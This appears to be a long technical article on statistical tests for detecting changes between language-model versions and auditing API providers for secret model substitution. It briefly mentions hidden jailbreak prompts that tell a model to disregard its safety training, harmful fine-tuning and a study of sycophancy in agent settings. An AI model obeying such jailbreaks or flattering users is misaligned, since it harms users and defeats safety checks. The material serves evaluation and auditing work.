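The standard KS cutoff assumes continuous data with no tied values, where D is the largest gap between the two cumulative shares across all 400 observed values. On a 1-to-5 scale, a gap can appear at only four scores, because both cumulative shares must reach 1 at a score of 5. The largest of four gaps tends to be smaller than the largest of 400, so two identical models produce smaller values of D than the standard calculation assumes. This makes a real difference look less unusual than it is.

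For the judge scores, a p-value that allows for the ties is about 0.13, a third of the standard value. The correct 5% cutoff for a table with these totals is a D of 0.11, for which the standard calculation gives p = 0.18. With the standard cutoff of 0.136, the test would flag two identical models as different less than 1% of the time, but it would also miss more real changes.

The problem is worst with two bins. Suppose the old model refuses 2 of 200 requests and the new model refuses 10 of 200. D is 0.04, and the standard KS p-value is 0.997. Fisher's exact test on the same counts gives a p-value of about 0.04, which is significant at the 5% level. Reading the KS result as "no change" would miss a fivefold rise in refusals.

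With many narrow bins, the bias is much smaller. Reinhart, Ventura and Athey (2015), in *Detecting changes in maps of gamma spectra with Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests*, searched for radioactive material with a detector that sorted gamma rays into 4,096 energy bins. When they simulated readings from an unchanged source, the p-values were skewed towards 1, but raising the threshold from 0.05 to 0.067 restored the intended 5% false-alarm rate. Word counts are closer to this case than to 1-to-5 judge scores, so ties were probably a minor issue for Dima and colleagues.

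Reinhart and colleagues then found the opposite bias in their field data. When they divided the area into large squares, 11.6% of the tests on ordinary background radiation were significant at the 0.05 level. The background varied within each square, which made successive readings differ more than the test allowed for, and ties only partly offset this. They kept the unadjusted test because the two errors nearly cancelled for small squares. In model evaluations, related prompts can likewise make p-values too small while ties make them too large, but these errors won't necessarily cancel.

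### Corrections for one sample and for two

Much of the statistical work on ties concerns the one-sample KS test, which compares one set of data with a distribution known in advance, such as the equal chances of a fair die. From this distribution, statisticians can calculate the exact probability of each value of D, even when the data contain ties. Conover published a method for one-sided tests in 1972, and Gleser published one for two-sided tests in 1985. Pettitt and Stephens studied the test for data in equally likely bins and provided tables of its values in 1977.

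In *Nonparametric Goodness-of-Fit Tests for Discrete Null Distributions*, Arnold and Emerson added the exact methods to the statistical software R. In one example, they drew 25 whole numbers at random from 1 to 10 and tested whether all ten were equally likely. The exact one-sided p-value was 0.77, while the standard calculation gave 0.92. In a toy example with three observations, the exact two-sided p-value was 0.074 and the standard one was 0.139.

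These methods do not directly apply to a comparison of two models, because the team has only a sample from the old model and does not know its true distribution. Treating the old model's 200 scores as its exact distribution would ignore half of the random variation and lower the standard p-value for the judge scores from 0.39 to 0.08. This shortcut is reasonable only if the team has so many scores from the old model that their sampling error is negligible.

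Arnold and Emerson explain that, in the two-sample case, the distribution of D depends on the distribution both models would share if nothing had changed, which the test does not specify. A permutation test avoids this problem by shuffling the model labels among the 400 observed scores and recalculating D each time. Each shuffle contains the same ties as the original data. Konstantinou and colleagues note that the method is valid for small samples and for data that are not continuous.

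The p-value should count shuffles whose D equals the observed one as well as those whose D is larger. Reinhart and colleagues describe it as the share of shuffles with a larger D, which leaves out ties. That makes little difference when D can take many values, but on a five-point scale ties are common, and leaving them out would lower the p-value for the judge scores from 0.13 to about 0.08.

Software does not always make the correction automatically. According to R Documentation's *ks.test* page, R by default calculates an exact two-sample p-value, with or without ties, if the product of the two sample sizes is below 10,000. That excludes two batches of 100 or more answers each, so with 200 judge scores per model, the user has to ask for an exact or simulated p-value.

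Correcting for ties matters even more when a team combines tests. If three independent sets of scores each gave the result in the table, Fisher's method would give a combined p-value of about 0.05 from the permutation p-values and 0.47 from the standard ones.

### Which changes each test detects

The p-values for the judge scores range from 0.42 down to 0.055, depending on the test.

| Test | p-value |
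|---|---|
| Chi-square | 0.42 |
| KS, standard calculation | 0.39 |
| KS, permutation | about 0.13 |
| Cramér–von Mises, adjusted for ties | about 0.1 |
| Difference between average scores | 0.056 |
| Mann–Whitney rank test | 0.055 |

The chi-square test ignores the order of the scores, so it spreads its power over every kind of change. Statisticians can divide the chi-square statistic into a part that reflects the change in the average and other parts that reflect changes in spread and finer detail. Choulakian, Lockhart and Stephens discuss this for one-sample tests in *Cramér-von Mises statistics for discrete distributions*, and the same idea works here. The change in the average accounts for 3.64 of the 3.90. On one degree of freedom, 3.64 would give p = 0.056, but the full test has four degrees of freedom, and the other three add only 0.26 to the statistic while raising the threshold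 for significance.

The ordering of the tests reverses if the new model becomes more erratic but no better or worse on average. Suppose the old model's scores are (20, 40, 80, 40, 20) and the new model's are (36, 40, 48, 40, 36). Both average 3, so a test of averages detects no difference, and neither does a rank test. D is only 0.08, which is not significant even with a permutation test. The chi-square statistic is 17.1, with p = 0.002. The change can matter a great deal, because the share of answers with the lowest score has risen from 10% to 18%.

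The KS test is best at detecting a shift that moves many scores in the same direction across the middle of the scale. Konstantinou and colleagues point out that it has little power when distributions differ mainly in their tails (the extreme values). Rare but serious failures are usually in a tail, so KS is a poor choice for finding them.

The Cramér–von Mises test combines the squared gaps at all the scores, whereas KS uses only the largest gap. Arnold and Emerson recommend Cramér–von Mises when two distributions differ slightly over the whole range. The Anderson–Darling variant gives more weight to the tails. In simulations with 20 observations, Choulakian and colleagues found that tests based on cumulative distributions, including KS, were much better than chi-square at detecting a steady trend across the bins. They recommend Anderson–Darling for general use, partly because it also performed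 well when the probabilities rose at both ends of the scale.

These tests can give quite different results on small samples. Choulakian and colleagues give an example in which ten people chose their favourite among five versions of a photograph, ordered by tone. The counts were 0, 1, 0, 5 and 4. The chi-square test of equal preference has an exact p-value of 0.04, while KS and Cramér–von Mises are significant at around the 0.008 level. The chi-square test does not take into account that the preferences cluster at one end of the scale.

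Rank tests, such as Mann–Whitney, put all the answers in order and check whether one model's answers tend to rank higher. They need only the order, whereas a test of average scores assumes that going from 1 to 2 is as big an improvement as going from 4 to 5, which is questionable for marks from a judge model. For the judge scores, using a rank test instead of a test of averages makes almost no difference.

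The team should choose its test before it looks at the data. If it runs all six and reports the one it likes, it can nearly always find a p-value that supports the conclusion it wanted.

### When the bins have no natural order

Listing the judge scores in the order 1, 4, 2, 5, 3 would reduce D from 0.09 to 0.03, although no answer had changed. The chi-square statistic would still be 3.90. Scores have a natural order, but categories such as "complies", "refuses" and "other" do not, so any KS result for them depends partly on how someone arranged the table.

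Carruth, Tygert and Ward (2018), in *A comparison of the discrete Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic and the Euclidean distance*, recommend KS when the bins have a natural order and a measure that ignores order when they do not. *Goodness-of-fit tests for discrete data* (1977), a review in *Biometrics*, also recommends a version of KS designed for grouped data when categories are ordered, especially for small samples. Carruth and colleagues illustrate the advantage with a faulty random number generator that was supposed to produce numbers averaging 100 but produced the whole numbers from 100 to 109. KS gave p = 0.0075 and chi-square gave p = 0.999. No individual count was surprising, since each number appeared only once, but all ten numbers were at or above the intended average.

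An ordered scale may include a category that doesn't fit the order. *Hypothesis Testing for Quantifying LLM-Human Misalignment in Multiple Choice Settings* (Hong, Caldas and Liu, 2025) compared GPT-3.5-Turbo's survey answers with those of various groups of people on 498 contentious questions. One question asked how safe the respondent's community was, with options from "Very safe" to "Not at all safe", followed by "Refused". Refusing to answer is not a more extreme way of feeling unsafe, so the analyst should test that category separately.

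Hong and colleagues used both a chi-square statistic with permutation p-values and KS with the cutoff for continuous data. On the questions where people's answers varied least, chi-square found a significant difference for about 35% of the groups and KS for about 20%. The KS cutoff may explain part of this gap, although the tests also respond to different changes. Ties make significant KS results harder to obtain, so they don't weaken the main conclusion that the model represented people's opinions poorly, but they do make the "no difference" results less trustworthy.

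### KS against a rank-based test

In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, presented at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2026, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) used KS as a baseline for a more sensitive method of detecting providers that secretly serve a different model from the one they advertise. The substitute might be a quantised version, which stores the weights at lower precision to save money.

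Their test uses 100 prompts. For each prompt, it collects one answer from the provider and 100 from a trusted copy of the advertised model. The trusted copy orders possible next tokens (words or parts of words) from most to least likely, and each answer's score is the average logarithm of its tokens' positions in that order. The test then ranks the provider's answer among the 100 trusted answers to the same prompt, on a scale from 0 to 1. If the models are identical, the ranks should be spread evenly over that scale, and a Cramér–von Mises test checks whether they are. The method breaks ties at random so that they don't distort the p-value.

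The KS baseline used the same answers and scores but pooled them across prompts, comparing the provider's 100 scores with the trusted copy's 10,000. Zhu and colleagues varied the substitute model's share of the answers from 0% to 100% and averaged each test's power over that range.

| Change to the model | Rank-based test | KS |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma, 4-bit quantisation | 0.392 | 0.017 |
| Mistral, 4-bit quantisation | 0.586 | 0.330 |
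| Llama, 4-bit quantisation | 0.642 | 0.474 |
| Hidden jailbreak prompts (six cases) | 0.858 to 0.895 | 0.854 to 0.873 |

KS nearly matched the rank-based test on jailbreak prompts, which drastically change a model's answers by telling it to disregard its safety training. It also beat a kernel test in all six jailbreak cases. But it was almost useless for detecting 4-bit quantisation of Gemma, and none of the methods could reliably detect the milder 8-bit quantisation of Gemma or Mistral.

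Zhu and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama and Mistral models, each on 500 examples from either a harmless or a harmful dataset. The rank-based test had more power than KS throughout and detected changes within the first pass through the examples. A company that fine-tunes its own model could use this method, since it has the old model's weights and can generate as many reference answers as it likes.

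The comparison is somewhat unfair to KS. When Zhu and colleagues ran the same model on two kinds of graphics processor, KS gave a significant result in at most 0.4% of trials, although a test at the 0.05 level should do so in about 5% if the outputs are equivalent. The likely reason is that both sets of scores came from the same prompts, so differences between prompts largely cancelled out, but the standard KS cutoff still allows for them. The rank-based test gave a significant result in 6% to 9% of these trials, so its threshold was much more lenient in practice. A permutation test that shuffled the answers within each prompt would have given KS a false-positive rate of about 5%, and probably more power to detect subtle changes such as the quantisation of Gemma.

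## A serving fault that evaluations missed: how many responses a test needs

In August 2025, some users of Anthropic's Claude models complained that the answers had got worse, but the company's evaluations missed the problem. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) attributes it to three bugs in the systems that run the models. This was a serving fault rather than an effect of fine-tuning, but it is a good case for working out sample sizes because Anthropic published the share of requests that one of the bugs affected, a number developers rarely know after fine-tuning.

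### From 0.8% of requests to 16%

On 5 August, Anthropic's routing software began sending some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to the wrong servers, which were set up for an upcoming version with a much longer context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once). At first, about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests were misrouted. On 29 August, a routine change to how the company spread traffic across its servers increased the share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server.

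Anthropic normally checks its systems with benchmarks, safety evaluations, performance metrics, spot checks and a trial release to a small group. According to the postmortem, the evaluations missed the problems users were reporting partly because Claude often recovers well from an isolated mistake. Anthropic also admits that it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. Privacy rules kept its engineers from reading many of the bad conversations, and the three bugs caused different symptoms at different rates on different hardware, so the complaints didn't point to a single cause.

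A power calculation can address only the noise. It can't show how much of the failure was due to noise, because the postmortem gives neither the number of test responses nor the drop in quality on the wrong servers. The evaluations may not have reached those servers at all, in which case a larger test would have found nothing either. One of Anthropic's remedies is to run evaluations continuously on its production systems to catch errors like this one.

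### How a real difference moves the chi-square statistic

Noncentrality, written λ, measures how far a real difference moves the chi-square statistic. Suppose the old model puts a share p of its answers in some bin, the new model puts a share q there, and each model gives n answers. If the counts matched these shares exactly, the old model would have np answers in the bin. Homogeneity predicts n(p + q)/2 for each model, so the old model's count is off by n(p − q)/2. Squaring this and dividing by the expected count gives n(p − q)²/(2(p + q)). The new model's count is off by the same amount in the other direction, which doubles the contribution. Adding up the bins gives

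λ = n Σ (p − q)²/(p + q)

If nothing has changed, the chi-square statistic equals its degrees of freedom on average. A real difference adds λ to that average. *An Empirical Bayes Method for Chi-Squared Data* (2019) notes that a larger λ always means more power and proposes λ as the natural effect size for these tests.

With one degree of freedom, the statistic is the square of a normally distributed quantity centred on √λ. The result is significant when that quantity passes 1.96. For this to happen 80% of the time, the centre must be 0.84 higher, at 2.80, so 80% power requires a λ of about 2.80², or 7.85. With more degrees of freedom, the required λ can be found using tables or software. For three degrees of freedom, it is about 10.9. Haynam and Leone published such tables in 1970, according to *A Covariate-Adjusted Homogeneity Test with Application to Facial Recognition Accuracy Assessment*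 (2023).

Now take an invented model whose unsafe replies double after an update.

| Response | Old model | New model | (p − q)²/(p + q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful answer | 90% | 89% | 0.00006 |
| Refusal | 5% | 5% | 0 |
| Partial answer | 4% | 4% | 0 |
| Unsafe answer | 1% | 2% | 0.00333 |

The first and last rows both change by one percentage point, but the unsafe row contributes about 60 times as much, because a one-point change is far less likely to arise by chance in a bin that holds 1% of the answers than in one that holds 90%. The column adds up to 0.00339, and dividing 10.9 by that gives about 3,200 responses per model. If the team merges the first three rows and tests only safe against unsafe, the sum hardly changes, but λ has to reach only 7.85, so about 2,300 responses per model are enough.

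| Responses per model | Power with four bins | Power with two bins |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7% | 9% |
| 500 | 17% | 26% |
| 1,000 | 31% | 45% |
| 2,300 | 64% | 80% |
| 3,200 | 80% | 91% |

With 100 responses per model, the chance of detecting the change is barely above the 5% chance of a false alarm. Even that estimate is too high, because the formula relies on the chi-square approximation, which is unreliable when the expected counts are as small as one unsafe answer from the old model and two from the new one. Fisher's exact test would detect the doubling less than 1% of the time.

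These figures are numbers of independent units, such as distinct prompts. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) also advises researchers to plan sample sizes in independent units.

### Safety test sets are smaller than this

Ibrahim and colleagues tested their warm models on AdvBench, which has 520 prompts, and Cheung and Yang used 300 prompts. Anthropic tested Claude 2 on 328 prompts and it failed on four, a rate of about 1.2%, which is close to the rate in the invented example. If a successor had failed on eight, the p-value for the difference between the two models would have been nearly 0.4.

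A test of this size is adequate for detecting large changes. With 500 independent responses per model, a two-bin test has 80% power to detect a rise in unsafe answers from 1% to about 3.7%. A team that would release a model only if unsafe answers had less than doubled needs several times as many responses.

Power calculators often take Cohen's w, a standardised effect size, as an input. For two models, w is the square root of λ/N, where N is the total number of responses across both. Cohen's conventional labels are 0.1 for a small effect, 0.3 for medium and 0.5 for large. The doubling of unsafe answers has a w of 0.041, less than half the value for a small effect. A team that plans for a small effect with four bins would collect about 545 responses per model and have an 18% chance of detecting that unsafe answers had doubled. The labels don't reflect how much harm a change does, so it's better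 to base the calculation on the actual rates.

*Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) tests whether models flatter their users more when they work as agents, using 200 responses per group. It calculates that this sample gives 80% power to detect an effect of at least 0.28 on Cohen's h, a related measure for comparing two proportions. An h of 0.28 could be a rise from 50% to 64%, or from 1% to nearly 6%. Two hundred responses may well be enough to detect a change in a common behaviour such as flattery, but far too few for a rare one.

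### Using the same prompts for both models

Giving both models the same questions can greatly reduce the number of responses a test needs. In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) look only at questions that one version gets right and the other gets wrong, because the rest provide no evidence about which version is better. In one experiment, they ran part of Llama 3.3 70B's calculations at lower precision. Accuracy on 20,282 questions fell by 0.29 percentage points, and the two versions scored differently on 4.18% of the questions. Their pooled one-sided test gave p = 0.025, whereas treating the two runs as separate samples would have given about 0.28.

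At that level of churn, a paired test would need about 29,000 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a true drop of 0.3 points. An unpaired test would need about 337,000 for each version.

The saving is less certain for unsafe answers. If the new model gave unsafe answers to all the prompts that the old model did, as well as to others, about 800 prompts would be enough to detect the doubling. But if each model gave unsafe answers to a random set of prompts, the team would still need about 2,300. The team could find out which case is closer to the truth by running the old model twice on the same prompts in a pilot.

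*An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes another regression that Anthropic missed in 2026, caused by an instruction that told the model to keep its messages short. Several weeks of internal testing showed no regressions, and the company shipped the change on 16 April. When it later ran a broader set of evaluations, one showed a 3% drop for two models, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April. If the drop was, say, from 80% to 77%, an unpaired comparison would need about 2,900 questions per version to detect it reliably. A smaller test could miss such a drop, but so could a large test on the wrong tasks, and the broader set may have helped mainly by covering different tasks.

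### The choice of bins

Extra bins reduce the test's power unless they separate answers that change in different ways. If the team split the safe answers into nine categories and all nine shrank in proportion, the test would have nine degrees of freedom and need a λ of about 15.7. Detecting the doubling of unsafe answers would then take about 4,600 responses per model, twice as many as with two bins.

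Merging the wrong bins is much worse. Suppose the team only checks whether an answer is fully helpful, and puts refusals, partial answers and unsafe answers in one bin. That bin grows from 10% to 11% of responses, and the test needs about 14,800 responses per model because the extra unsafe answers are hard to detect among the other answers in that bin.

A refusal detector could miss the change. It would count unsafe answers as ordinary answers, since the model did what the user asked. The old model gives 90% helpful and 1% unsafe answers, and the new one gives 89% and 2%, so both total 91%. The refusal and partial rates are also unchanged, so λ is zero and no sample is large enough to detect the change.

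The team should therefore give each failure it fears its own bin and test that bin directly. It has to choose these bins, like the test itself, before seeing the results. *A validity-guided workflow* recommends keeping the number of such tests small and correcting for multiple comparisons if there is more than one.

### A fault in a fraction of the traffic

Suppose a fault affects a share f of responses. If healthy responses fall into a bin with probability p and faulty ones with probability r, the overall probability becomes p + f(r − p). The fault therefore changes the bin's probability by f(r − p), and λ has f² in its numerator because it squares this change.

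When healthy responses often fall into the bin, the denominator stays close to 2p as f shrinks. λ then shrinks in proportion to f², and the sample needed grows as 1/f², so halving the share of faulty responses quadruples the number a team must collect. When healthy responses almost never fall into the bin, p is close to zero and the denominator is roughly fr. One f cancels, so the sample needed grows only as 1/f.

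The next table applies this to the lowest and highest shares in Anthropic's routing bug, with invented figures for the damage. In the first row, 20% of healthy responses and 40% of faulty ones are wrong. In the second row, half of the faulty responses and none of the healthy ones contain visibly garbled text. Each entry is the number of responses needed from each system for 80% power.

| Effect of the fault | 0.8% of requests affected | 16% of requests affected |
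|---|---|---|
| More wrong answers | about 984,000 | about 2,600 |
| Garbled text | about 2,000 | about 100 |

On these assumptions, a team that only marked answers right or wrong could have caught the fault during its worst hour with a fairly large evaluation. In early August, the team would have needed nearly a million answers from each system. Checking for garbled text would have been practical at either stage.

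Another of Anthropic's bugs, a misconfiguration, did produce distinctive output. From 25 August, models sometimes inserted Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English prompts, or made obvious syntax errors in code. Anthropic has since added a test for unexpected characters to its deployment process. The test takes little compute, but it would not detect a fluent answer that is worse.

Researchers who audit model providers face the same problem when a provider secretly sends a fraction of requests to a cheaper model. In *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026) asked the service for random digits or coin flips, because each model is biased in its own way when asked for random output. They measured how many requests it took for a partly substituted batch to look more suspicious, 95% of the time, than one with no substitutions. The typical number was about 64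 when 5% of requests went to the other model, 32 at 10%, 16 at 20% and 8 at 40%, so doubling the substituted share almost exactly halved the number of requests needed.

That measure ranks batches but doesn't fix a false-alarm rate in advance. The audit that Zhang and colleagues deployed does, and the number of requests it needs grows as 1/f². With 80 requests and 30% substitution, it detected the switch 85% of the time on average across 218 of the 272 model pairs they tried. The average excludes the other 54 pairs, many of which were closely related models whose answers were too alike.

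*API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, uses a bin that ordinary text rarely falls into. It calculates how improbable each answer's words are under the advertised model, adjusting for the randomness setting the provider seems to use, and counts the answers that are more than three standard deviations more surprising than expected. With 200 requests and 10% substitution, its power against the main substitutes ranged from 0.33 to 1.00 across four combinations of model and request style. The rank-based test of Zhu and colleagues and a kernel test each had zero power in the two combinations where *API-TAIL* tried them.

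The zeros partly reflect how hard the task was. The researchers calibrated every test to tolerate between 16 and 19 honest ways of running the model, which can easily hide a small shift in the whole distribution. *API-TAIL* also failed in one case. It never detected an older Qwen model from the developer's own platform that answered 10% of requests in the ordinary user setting, even with 400 requests. Presumably, few of that model's answers were surprising enough to land in the tail.

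### Errors by the judge

The calculations so far assume that every answer ends up in the right bin. Suppose a judge model catches 90% of unsafe answers but also flags 2% of safe ones. When the true unsafe rate doubles from 1% to 2%, the rate of flagged answers rises by less than a third, from 2.88% to 3.76%. A test with two bins then needs about 6,500 responses per model instead of 2,300.

The judge's false alarms account for most of the extra responses needed, because they fill a bin that should be nearly empty. If the judge missed 10% of unsafe answers but never flagged a safe one, the team would need only about 2,600 responses. False alarms have an even larger effect in the garbled-text example, where 0.8% of requests are affected. A detector that wrongly flags 2% of healthy answers raises the requirement there from about 2,000 responses to about 22,000.

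It often makes sense to have people read every answer the judge flags. In the unsafe-answer example, they would read about 29 of every 1,000 old answers and 38 of every 1,000 new ones. If the readers are accurate, this removes the false alarms. It doesn't recover the unsafe answers the judge missed, so the team also needs to estimate how many it missed by reading a sample of the unflagged answers.

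Collecting more responses doesn't help if the new model's style changes the judge's error rate. This can happen when the judge is a keyword rule and the new model refuses more gently. If the judge flagged 3% of the new model's safe answers instead of 2%, the flagged rate would rise by about one percentage point even if the unsafe rate stayed the same, and a large enough test would find that rise highly significant. A drop in the judge's false alarms can also hide a real rise in unsafe answers.

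### When no unsafe answer appears

If a team sees no unsafe answers among n independent responses, the rule of three gives an approximate 95% upper limit of 3/n for the true rate. A model with unsafe rate p produces n safe answers in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, and setting this to 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, since the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3. With no unsafe answers in 100 responses, the limit is therefore about 3%. Lowering it to 1% takes 300 responses without an unsafe answer, and lowering it to 0.1% takes 3,000.

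When neither model gives an unsafe answer, the team learns almost nothing from comparing them. Fisher's exact test gives p = 1 whether the team collected ten responses from each model or ten thousand. After 300 safe responses from each, the old model's true rate of unsafe answers could be 1 in 10,000 and the new model's close to 1 in 100, nearly a hundredfold increase. The team can still report that both rates are probably below 1%, which may be enough for some uses.

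A team can use the same arithmetic to work out how many responses it needs to see a fault at least once. If 0.8% of requests are faulty and half of those produce garbled text, 3/0.004 = 750 responses give a 95% chance of at least one garbled answer. If 16% of requests are faulty, fewer than 40 responses are enough. This method needs fewer responses than the chi-square comparison because a single garbled answer triggers the alarm, but it works only if healthy systems almost never produce one. Keeping the false-alarm rate to 5% over 750 responses requires a healthy system to produce garbled text less than about once in 15,000 answers, by the formula in Zhang and colleagues' analysis.

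### Power calculated after the result

After a non-significant result, a team may calculate its test's "observed" or "achieved" power by putting the observed difference into the power formula as if it were the true one. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* reports achieved power of 0.42 to 0.80 for its comparisons of individual models.

Observed power adds no information beyond the p-value, which determines it. With one degree of freedom and a 0.05 threshold, p = 0.05 always corresponds to observed power of about 50%. A p-value of 0.08 corresponds to 42%, and 0.005 to 80%. In the earlier customer-service example, refusals rose from 30 to 38 in 200 answers, which gives p = 0.29 and observed power of 19%. Any team with the same p-value would get 19%, however many answers it had tested.

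With more bins, observed power can also be misleadingly high. The chi-square statistic includes random variation as well as any real difference, so using the whole statistic to estimate λ gives too high a value on average. With four bins and two identical models, the statistic averages 3. Putting 3 into the formula as λ gives observed power of 27%, although there is no difference to detect. *An Empirical Bayes Method for Chi-Squared Data* adds that estimates of λ become very misleading when researchers select particular chi-square values, such as the largest, without accounting for the selection.

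A power calculation is useful when the difference it assumes is chosen independently of the observed result. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) recommends calculating the sample size before the study, from the smallest difference that would matter clinically. The customer-service team could have worked out in advance that detecting a rise in refusals from 15% to 20% takes about 900 answers from each model. Showing that the change is smaller than 5 points requires a separate calculation. With only 200 answers tested, the team can learn more from the confidence interval for the change than from calculating observed power.

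## Llama 3 after 42 training steps: when equality is already false

With enough data and a suitable statistic, a test can detect almost any fine-tuning. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) trained Meta's Llama 3 on computer code for 42 small steps. They then compared about 250 short continuations of Wikipedia text from the original model with about 250 from the fine-tuned one, and their test detected the difference more than half the time. A team that has fine-tuned its own model already knows the two versions differ, so it's unclear what testing the null hypothesis that they are equal can add.

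### Twenty-five snippets of Wikipedia

Gao and colleagues wanted to let customers check which model a provider is running, a problem Zhu and colleagues later took up with their rank-based test. A provider may quantise a model, fine-tune it or add a watermark (a hidden pattern in word choice that identifies the text later). The customer tests whether answers from the provider and from a trusted copy of the model come from the same distribution.

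In the main experiments, each prompt was a 100-character string from Wikipedia in one of five languages, with an instruction to continue the paragraph. The researchers used 25 prompts and sampled an average of ten completions per prompt from each version, with at most 50 tokens per completion. They repeated the experiment with ten different sets of prompts. They used no judge model or keyword rule, so any change in wording could count as a difference.

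### Why whole strings make poor bins

The most literal chi-square test on this text would give every possible completion of each prompt its own bin. Llama 3 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so 50-token completions of 25 prompts would need more than 10²⁵⁶ bins.

If no completion occurs twice, the table has 500 rows, each with a count of 1 for one model and 0 for the other. Every expected count is 0.5, so each row adds exactly 1 to the chi-square statistic. The total is 500 on 499 degrees of freedom, which gives p = 0.48. The result would be the same even if the second model wrote only recipes. A permutation test doesn't help, because every shuffle also gives a statistic of 500, so the p-value is always 1.

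Statisticians have designed versions of the test for sparse tables like this. In the one that Gao and colleagues tried, a string that one model produced a times and the other b times contributes

((a − b)² − a − b)/(a + b)

A string that appears only once contributes 0. A string that one model produced twice contributes +1, and a string that each model produced once contributes −1. The statistic therefore compares repeats within a model with repeats across models. It is zero for any pair of models if no string repeats.

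### Counting matching positions

A kernel two-sample test replaces the bins with a kernel, a function that scores how similar two answers are. The test statistic, called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), combines three averages:

MMD = (average similarity within the old model's answers) + (average similarity within the new model's answers) − 2 × (average similarity between the two)

If the models are identical, the result differs from zero only by chance. A kernel that scores 1 for identical strings and 0 for all others has the same problem as the chi-square test. Gao and colleagues got the best results with a kernel that counts the positions where two completions have the same token. Two completions that both begin "The bank was founded in" score several matches even if no later tokens match.

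The MMD for this kernel equals the sum, over every position and every token, of the squared difference between the two models' probabilities of putting that token there. If the old model opens with "The" 60% of the time and "A" 40% of the time, and the new model opens with each 50% of the time, the first position contributes 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02. In effect, the test uses a separate set of bins for each position, which works because individual tokens repeat often even when whole strings never do.

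The next table gives the share of comparisons in which each kernel detected a change to the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, with ten completions per prompt.

| Change | Matching positions | Identical strings |
|---|---|---|
| Watermark | 1.00 | 0.04 |
| 4-bit quantisation | 0.93 | 0.05 |
| 8-bit quantisation | 0.79 | 0.04 |
| None (false alarms) | 0.05 | 0.01 |

The identical-strings test did better on programming tasks, where it detected 4-bit quantisation 77% of the time. This is presumably because short pieces of code repeat more often than prose. The chi-square test and the other conventional tests worked reasonably well on completions of up to about five tokens, but lost most of their power on longer ones.

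The matching-positions test can't detect changes that affect only how tokens combine. Suppose the old model answers "take aspirin" half the time and "avoid alcohol" the other half, and the new model answers "avoid aspirin" and "take alcohol" equally often. Each word is as common in each position as before, so the MMD is exactly zero.

That may be why the test had far less power against half-precision weights, which store each number in 16 bits instead of 32, than against the other changes. Its power rose only slowly as Gao and colleagues increased the sample to 100 completions per prompt. The conventional tests eventually detected the change every time, so the two distributions did differ, but the test that was best overall would often have found no significant difference.

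### Fine-tuning on code, testing on Wikipedia

Gao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 on 1,000 examples at a learning rate of 0.000001, producing one version from Wikipedia text similar to the test prompts and another from a dataset of programming instructions. Their training algorithm typically moves a weight by no more than about the learning rate at each step, so after 42 steps few weights would have moved by more than about 0.00004.

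After 42 steps, a single pass through the data, the matching-positions test detected changes in both the model trained on Wikipedia and the one trained on code with more than 50% power. It detected the change in the Wikipedia model earlier, but the code model had also changed enough for the test to detect it on ordinary prose. The researchers conclude that the effects of full fine-tuning are hard to confine to one kind of text.

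A team that ran the test only once could still have missed the change and believed that training on code had not affected the model's prose.

### Detecting a single training step

Later methods detect much smaller changes. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, send the model the prompt "x" and request one token. Some providers also return the log probabilities that the model gave to the most likely tokens. The test compares the averages of these log probabilities, not the returned tokens, before and after a suspected change, and uses a permutation test to calculate the p-value.

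To measure sensitivity, the researchers made 58 altered versions of each of five small models by fine-tuning, adding noise to the weights or deleting some weights. They scored each method by its AUC, the probability that a changed model looks more suspicious than an unchanged one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Log probabilities scored 0.915 overall and could detect one step of fine-tuning on one example. The matching-positions test scored 0.670.

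*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs only the text a model returns. The researchers developed it because only 23% of the endpoints they could reach on OpenRouter, a large marketplace for models, returned log probabilities. (An endpoint is a model as served by a particular provider.) They set the temperature, which controls the randomness in word choice, to its minimum, so that a model normally gives the same first token every time. Then they search for prompts on which two or more tokens are almost tied as the most likely first token. On these "border inputs", a tiny change in the weights can break the tie, so that a model that used to alternate between two answers gives only one.

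The researchers compare the answers using total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of category probabilities. If the old model splits evenly between two tokens and the new one always gives the first, the distance is 0.5. This method sorts the outputs into only two or three bins per prompt, yet it detected a single step of fine-tuning with an AUC of 0.87. A test on binned outputs can still be sensitive if the model is close to undecided on the prompts used.

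*One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, 2026) also used very short answers, but to tell models apart. It gave 165 models requests such as "Name a random number between 1 and 100", in four languages. Like the random digits and coin flips that Zhang and colleagues used, these requests expose each model's biases. Qwen3-Max, for example, answered 42 all 30 times in English. Using all 40 combinations of task and language, the method could be set so that it rejected 7.3% of genuine models and accepted 7.3% of impostors.

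| Method | What it uses | Smallest change | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching positions | 50-token completions | 42 steps, power above 50% | $146 a year |
| Log probabilities | Probabilities for one token | 1 step | $0.14 a year |
| Border inputs | One token on near-tied prompts | 1 step, AUC 0.87 | $2.20 a year |
| One-word answers | Habits in "random" choices | A different model | Up to a few cents per audit |

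The yearly figures assume hourly checks at OpenAI's GPT-4.1 prices. Bruckner did not test deliberately small changes, so the last row doesn't show that the method would miss fine-tuning.

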